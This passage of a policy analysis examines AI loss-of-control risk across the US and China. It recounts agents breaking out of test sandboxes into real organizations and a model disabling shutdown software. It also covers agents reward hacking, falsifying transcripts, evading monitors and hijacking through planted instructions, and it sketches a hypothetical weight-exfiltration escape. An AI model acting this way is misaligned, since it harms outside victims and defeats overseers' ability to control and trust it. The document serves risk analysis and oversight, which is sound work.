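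Critics fear that this has already happened. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it misdescribes China and may come true if enough people act on it. He states his view of who is competing in the title of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. In support of this view, Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. But China's latest five-year plan promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build it.

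Writers in Lawfare add that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. Knowledge of AI also spreads to other countries, so a country that takes the lead may speed up its competitors. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, warns that most Washington think tanks have adopted winner-takes-all thinking, which makes a war over Taiwan more likely.

These objections are strongest against Aschenbrenner and the commission. Brakel would agree with nearly all of them, and he bases his case against racing on loss of control. But the commission's proposal, which came two months after his reply, shows how easily officials can accept that AGI will be enormously powerful without accepting that it may be uncontrollable. Rendall and colleagues point out that many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which leads them to neglect the danger of rogue AI but may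 also make them less likely to attack a rival's AI program. Advocates who convince policymakers that superintelligence is real could therefore increase the risk of a preventive war, unless they also convince them that winning the race would not make the country safe.

The framing may also encourage secrecy and military control. The original Manhattan Project was a secret program run by the army, and a modern version would put the most dangerous work where few outside researchers could check it. Officials would also find it harder to share safety methods with China. Gladstone and CNAS can reply that they wanted civilian agencies in charge. Gladstone proposed a civilian regulator, while CNAS wanted CAISI, also civilian, to lead on AI risks and Congress to protect whistleblowers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues,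 2025), a RAND report, treats the subject as emergency planning for essential services. Still, people who involve the security agencies cannot control what those agencies do next, and the government's benchmark for frontier models is already classified.

Finally, critics object that the framing presents a shared danger as a Chinese one. This objection applies most to Drexel and Kelley, who wrote mainly about China even though they conceded that the United States ran a high risk of damaging failures because it was pioneering the technology. CNAS researchers have since pointed out that the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment came from OpenAI, in July 2026. Kelley said in 2023 that few people in China were warning about AI and that their influence was unclear. Carnegie Endowment (2025) later described a Chinese AI safety body, CnAISDA, that included Yao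 and a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, though the exact relationship was uncertain.

Drexel and Kelley could answer that their point was about concealment. A national safety association does little to make a provincial official report bad news to his superiors, and officials in China did cover up SARS. That defense is reasonable, but it is a better reason to worry that warnings from China would come late than to accept their claim that accidents are most likely there.

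Some advocates have answered this objection by going to China. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe visiting two weeks before President Trump met Xi there in May 2026. They went as researchers, with no government role, to make what they called "the American case" on loss of control, and they presented it to their hosts as a shared cause.

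## Have frontier systems already escaped their developers' control?

In 2026, AI agents from two American companies broke into the computers of organizations that nobody had told them to attack. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as running programs or searching the web. The companies found out days or months later, but they could stop the agents once they knew. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that oversight failed, but much weaker evidence that a system can escape permanently.

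### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but agents running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

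METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on the scale of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work on to still more agents.

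The agents did all this to pass a test. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for answers, but adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make.

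Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems. The staff began stopping the test runs, and on July 20 the two companies compared evidence and realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed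 its role on July 21. By July 23 it had shut down the family of research models, except for one version that staff found and shut down on July 29.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents in training began leaving one another messages in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the outage did not realize what the agents' message board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed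 to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some should have triggered an earlier response.

METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they would examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says it flagged any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

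The message count is fairly reliable because METR had a copy of the message board. The history of missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. METR did not check that history, and it is credible mainly because it embarrasses OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified the organizations on July 27. Neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed anything.

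All three incidents happened in hacking exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

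Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

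Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A failure that rare would be easy to miss in a small trial, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to see it several times.

The first search also missed a case. In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no other case as severe.

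### Government systems, American and foreign

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models in Britain, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, again without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the institute reported on August 4. The institute counted 19 such actions in 122 runs.

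On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department said it found no evidence of any impact.

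These incidents were minor compared with the one at Hugging Face. In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. American analysts usually apply the shared-vulnerability argument to China, but for Australia it applies to the United States. Australia had no authority over how OpenAI tested or supervised the agent. Unless its own defenses caught the agent, it depended on OpenAI to notice and report what had happened. An Australian official could use the argument to ask Washington for safer laboratories and prompt warnings, the same things Washington might want from Beijing.

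By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The count does not show how serious each case was. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Late discovery matters to security agencies because a victim may respond before anyone knows who is responsible, as the players in RAND's exercise had to. OpenAI and Hugging Face were willing to share evidence but still took four days after the public announcement to connect the attack to OpenAI. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government might have spent those days suspecting another state.

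### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

One reading of these incidents is that people set up the tests badly and the models did roughly what they were told. Anthropic took this view in July, when it called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were told to break into something and given false information about where they were. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise blames the supply chain for evaluations, since the same partner built the tests behind all four Anthropic incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

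This reading explains much of what happened. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The models also lacked protections that customers' versions have. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

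But in September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

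The British incident is also hard to blame on an accidental connection, because the testers had deliberately provided internet access. At OpenAI, some agents recognized the problem in their written reasoning and continued anyway, including one that wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part, so the situation did not make the attack inevitable.

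A faulty setup does not rule out misalignment, since faults in training can produce it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had allowed cheating or that reviewers had found vulnerable to it. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its confinement and attack outside systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several public Claude models. Because the outside systems were also simulated, the experiment cannot show how often the trained model would attack real ones.

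Most plausibly, errors in the tests gave the models an opportunity that better-aligned models would not have taken. Better testing would prevent many such incidents, but people will keep making mistakes. In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

The incidents only partly resemble the power-seeking that many safety researchers fear. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or coordinated with other agents. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test, but OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is a limited form of the behavior safety researchers predict, in which a system collects resources because they would help with almost any goal.

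### Whether anyone lost control

The broader definitions of loss of control, in the European code of practice and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would probably cover these events. They look like deviations on Apollo Research's scale, since nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near the scale's threshold for bounded loss of control. IST's definition also fits poorly, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point during the attack but did not know it needed to. OpenAI seems right to call the incident a "warning shot" rather than a completed loss of control.

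Reversing what the agents had done was harder than stopping them. Responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. Some private data had left Hugging Face, and shutting down a model could not retrieve it. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

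Developers also need records they can trust. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment by its models, but one set of new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them on the old transcripts. The model's written reasoning had led the monitors to misclassify its environment as simulated. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that attack, so they may do less well against new kinds of behavior.

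No company has reported a model that kept running after its developers tried to shut it down. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of its first three incidents. The 2026 records therefore support only part of the first step of the shared-vulnerability argument. Agents can get out of the environments developers put them in and harm outsiders, but nobody has yet had to stop an agent that could run somewhere else.

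### The pauses in training

OpenAI halted some of its training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI announced the pause in August and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also said that the pause did not stop all research. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

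The second pause became public on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on US government sites, but those incidents probably did not cause it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun around September 20. The Straits Times attributes it to the research model that had exploited the configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defenses. The agents found new ways to escape and reach the internet, and the company says it has since closed them.

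Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal cyber tests. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By August 31, both sets of cyber tests and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. In April, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month because its checks could not keep up. It found problems with more than 10 percent of the tasks.

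Outside checks of these repairs are incomplete. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from other periods. A separate METR report on Anthropic, from November, covers how far AI has sped up the company's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. METR and Redwood reported on October 22 that a pilot review at OpenAI had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

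## How likely is a loss of control at a Chinese laboratory?

The companies whose agents are known to have broken into outside systems in 2026 are all American. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), Meta. No Chinese laboratory has reported such a break-in. This is too little evidence to estimate a probability, but outsiders can still examine how capable Chinese models are, how they behave in tests, how much their developers disclose and what Chinese officials require.

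### The capability gap

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That comparison does not separate models by country, but it is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models.

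Hacking ability matters more than general ability for an escape. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to 10 months through most of 2025. It puts less weight on the network result, which comes from a smaller set of tests. Its simulated networks also had no defenders.

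CAISI, the US testing body, found a wider gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of correct answers. Under this method, a model's chance of solving a task rises with its ability relative to the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the nine were not public, which made them harder for a developer to train on. The choice of benchmark also explains how China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) could put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5,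 but 46 percent compared with 79 percent on a test of abstract reasoning. An average over easy tests can therefore show a small percentage gap even when the gap in months is large.

The gap may have grown again since the summer. A late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and find American models harder to distill. That figure is a rough estimate, and the same article cites an Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

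A smaller gap between American and Chinese laboratories brings the danger sooner. Suppose that in January 2028 American laboratories develop AI capable of a lasting escape. Chinese laboratories would do so in August if they were seven months behind, and in May if they were four months behind. The smaller gap would also give them less time to learn from American accidents, and everyone else less time to strengthen their defenses.

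A Chinese model doesn't need to be the best in the world to escape. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than how they rank, because rankings lead to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He is mostly concerned with what the Chinese government could do with AI, but the point also applies to loss of control. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6, an American model, broke into outside systems. In July, both the British and the American testers judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about equal to the released version of Opus 4.6 at hacking. So at least one Chinese laboratory already has a model with roughly the skill that the January break-in required.

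Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, is even more skilled. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average on the simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The test measured ability, and a model that can attack a network when told to may never do so otherwise.

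### Obeying the wrong person

The most widely quoted evidence against Chinese models concerns a different failing, their readiness to follow malicious instructions. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. In the simulation, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

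CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, website or file that an agent will read, so that the agent does what the attacker wants. This is misuse rather than loss of control, because a user who notices a hijacked agent can normally shut it down. Remler cites the 12-to-one figure in arguing that Chinese AI threatens the United States. The figure is good evidence that criminals and spies could exploit DeepSeek's agents, but weak evidence about whether those agents would resist DeepSeek.

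There is an indirect connection, since a company that neglects one kind of safety training may neglect another. But the 2025 result no longer holds for all Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also withstood custom attacks for longer than other open-weight models had, though not for as long as closed American ones. It did worse at preventing misuse. It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

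An earlier CAISI evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered only capability, censorship and popularity. None of these evaluations tested whether a model would resist its own developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The more basic problem is that the American government has published hardly any tests of Chinese models for loss of control.

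### Resisting shutdown and leaving the sandbox

Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations of whether it would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39 percent of tests, the model disabled the shutdown software after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

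The fall from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model was trying to finish its work and had no strong aim of staying switched on. Fangcun's researchers interpret it the same way. The result is only partly reassuring, because developers have to remember to give the instruction, and 2 percent is still a lot for a model that processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (units of text) in a week on one platform. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and it found the model safer than its predecessors in several tests. Fangcun did not show that American models would do better on the same tests.

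The model also often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to nearly American levels within a few months. As test awareness spreads, good behavior in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

In August, news stories said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a UK government institute's test environment. The test was actually run by Frontier Security, an American company, using the institute's free sandbox software, which is meant to confine a model while testers study it. The institute said that the company had offered no evidence for its claims and that the problem came from how the company had set up the software. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that the sandbox allowed access to a list of websites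 including GitHub, where developers share code, and that the model went straight there. Kimi K3 did not try to break into anyone else's systems. The test shows that it will use an opening that someone has left, but it did not have to break out.

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found that all of the laboratories were struggling with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek described agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model found another route to GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Researchers at Alibaba compared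 several companies' models and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox for answers. They did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, and Alibaba competes with Z.ai.

At the end of 2025, an Alibaba-linked team described the most striking Chinese case in a paper on ROME, an agent it had trained to write and run code. The company's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team at first suspected an ordinary security breach, but then matched the alerts to times when the agent was using its tools. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. Gathering computing resources without permission is closer to what safety researchers fear than anything in CAISI's tests. But the firewall caught the activity, and the team could stop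 the training. The paper also gives too little detail for outsiders to check what the agent was trying to do.

These cases seem similar in kind to the American ones. None of the papers Colville read describes a model breaking through a properly secured sandbox or harming another organization's systems. In one older set of hacking exercises, CAISI found that OpenAI models looked up answers online, while the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it tested did not, perhaps because the Chinese models were less capable.

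### What Chinese laboratories disclose

The lack of a known Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face incident is only weak reassurance, because such an incident would probably not become public. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville notes that American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either. Hugging Face nonetheless announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A Chinese victim would probably tell the authorities rather than the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said that future findings would appear in state databases.

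If Chinese laboratories had four serious break-ins this year, and each had a one-in-four chance of becoming public, there would be about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) that outsiders had heard of none of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lack of public reports is only weak evidence of safety.

Published safety results are scarce too. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026, and found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis did not count general statements about safe training or apply a main model's results to its smaller versions, which lowers the percentage. The firm warned against treating the lack of published results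 as proof that the companies had not tested their models.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a similar limitation, because it relies heavily on what companies make public. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades of around D, well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Meta and xAI scored about the same as the Chinese companies, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its grade.

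### Chinese rules and official belief

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since at least September 2024. A safety framework issued that month under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later connected that principle to threats to human survival.

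*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones, and that the speed and direction of this process might go beyond human control. It also makes promoting AI innovation the foremost task. The committee's frameworks only make recommendations, so they are mainly useful as evidence of what officials worry about.

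Chinese officials have begun to write more specific rules. In May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that get past sandboxes and attack real systems, as had just happened in America.

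President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". His government's private views are harder to judge. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on September 13. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* describes it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the newspaper that this matched private thinking in Xi's government. But a Reuters report emphasizes Chen's warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen could hold both fears, but fear of American models would not by itself make him stricter with Chinese laboratories.

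Other signs suggest that the concern is real but contested. On September 30, Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute in Beijing, argued in a Party newspaper used to train officials that nobody should deploy superintelligence until its controllability is assured. Tang Jie of Z.ai, however, has said that his company is aiming for superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the Chinese framing, in which policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that the state can manage.

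### Recklessness and regulation

There is good evidence that several Chinese companies have weaker safeguards against misuse and disclose little, although GLM-5.2 shows that safeguards vary a good deal between models. Neither shortcoming shows that Chinese developers are more reckless about keeping control of their own systems. American companies had better safeguards for customers and still lost track of their agents, partly because they had switched some safeguards off for testing.

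The opposing claim, that China regulates AI more tightly than the United States, is correct about public releases. Chinese developers must register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before deployment, while the American government's early testing of frontier models is voluntary. Remler dismisses the Chinese system as "an instrument of political control". He has a point, because a check for forbidden political content does not reveal whether an agent would resist shutdown. But the Chinese Communist Party also has a strong reason to want AI that obeys, since it tolerates no rival power.

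A bigger problem is that an assessment at the point of release would have come too late to prevent the American break-ins or the ROME incident, which happened earlier, during training and testing. The May policy on agents could help, but its instruction that developers improve their abilities is hard to enforce until the mandatory standard sets a measurable requirement. China's rules probably give officials more power to intervene once they know about a problem, without making laboratories much more likely to notice one.

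For now, a loss of control that does grave and lasting harm is probably less likely at a Chinese laboratory than at an American one, mainly because Chinese models are weaker. But a Chinese laboratory could still have smaller incidents, even with less compute. Anthropic's first review found about one break-in for every 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a laboratory that did 20,000 similar runs would have a 57 percent chance of at least one break-in. This estimate is crude, because Anthropic's cases came from a few faulty tests. If Chinese models caught up, the published evidence would give no good reason to expect Chinese laboratories to be safer than American ones, and their secrecy would be a reason to worry more.

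### After the weights are released

The points above apply only to a model that the laboratory has kept to itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs a copy controls it. UK AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor use or ban users, and that safeguards such as trained refusals are often easy to remove. If DeepSeek discovered that one of its released models was dangerously misaligned, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone delete the old one.

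Releasing a model's weights lets more operators run it, and many of them will be less careful than the laboratory. Release is not in itself a loss of control, since every operator can still switch off its own copy. Running the models is also cheap. A full attempt on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A Chinese model could therefore escape its operator's control in the United States, where Chinese regulators have no authority and American regulators may not know that it is running.

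Open weights also help the people trying to prevent this. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's cooperation. Hugging Face used the same model to investigate the July attack because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. But outsiders can examine only the finished model, not the training runs that produced it, and ROME's behavior was discovered during training. Not all Chinese developers publish their weights, either. Alibaba has kept its large Qwen 4 model closed, so outsiders can test it only through the access Alibaba allows.

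## Could the United States detect and stop a loss of control abroad?

The United States would probably learn of a loss of control in China only after the system had reached networks outside the laboratory. Officials could still limit the damage, but most of their options would depend on companies or other governments.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies could not know whether Soviet leaders had decided to attack, so they identified the preparations an attack would require, such as moving troops and stockpiling equipment, and watched for those. This method is called indications and warning, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt it to AI.

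Analysts first define the outcome they fear, here a loss of control, and then list behavior that might precede it. An indicator is something that could happen, such as a model disabling its own shutdown program, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorization, pursuing a wrongly learned goal, and gradually drifting from safe behavior.

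Analysts can use the list to decide what evidence to collect. A model that is acquiring resources should leave traces such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, or data leaving the system. Scheming is harder to spot, and the best evidence may be gaps or invented justifications in the model's written reasoning.

Finally, analysts decide in advance how much evidence would justify raising the alarm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, and Level 3 includes two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the controls have failed and people can do little to contain large-scale harm.

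The events of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, which suggests Level 1, but they also took an outside company's data and showed several indicators at once, which suggests Level 4. The ambiguity matters because a laboratory's most dangerous model may be one it has not yet released.

### An imagined escape

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not discuss foreign laboratories, where evidence would be hardest to collect. In the following hypothetical scenario, a Chinese company is training an unreleased model.

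| Day | Invented event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model behaves better when its written reasoning mentions a test | The laboratory |
| 4 | Its agents create administrator accounts and take over chips assigned to other work | The laboratory and whoever runs its data center |
| 6 | The agents copy the model's weights to rented servers in another country | The laboratory, the server company and perhaps an intelligence agency |
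| 8 | The copies break into companies in several countries, including the United States | The victims and their security firms |
| 10 | The laboratory takes its public chatbot offline | Anyone |

Without a spy in the company or access to its network, American agencies would miss everything before the sixth day. Satellites can photograph a data center and measure its heat, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Even the copying might not stand out, because a terabyte of weights takes only a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and AI companies move large amounts of data all the time.

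The break-ins on the eighth day would be the first clear sign in the United States, and they would look like Chinese hacking. Participants in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe wanted a quick way to tell whether such an attack was deliberate or accidental. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

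If the company had published the weights of a previous model, outsiders could already have tested whether that model deceived its users or resisted shutdown. Evidence that it did either would be a reason to watch the company more closely, though it would not show that the model's successor had escaped.

Any monitoring system will also raise false alarms. Suppose that a real escape happens in one week out of 1,000, that American analysts would notice 90 percent of escapes, and that they also raise the alarm in 2 percent of ordinary weeks. The chance that any given alarm is real would be

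(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent.

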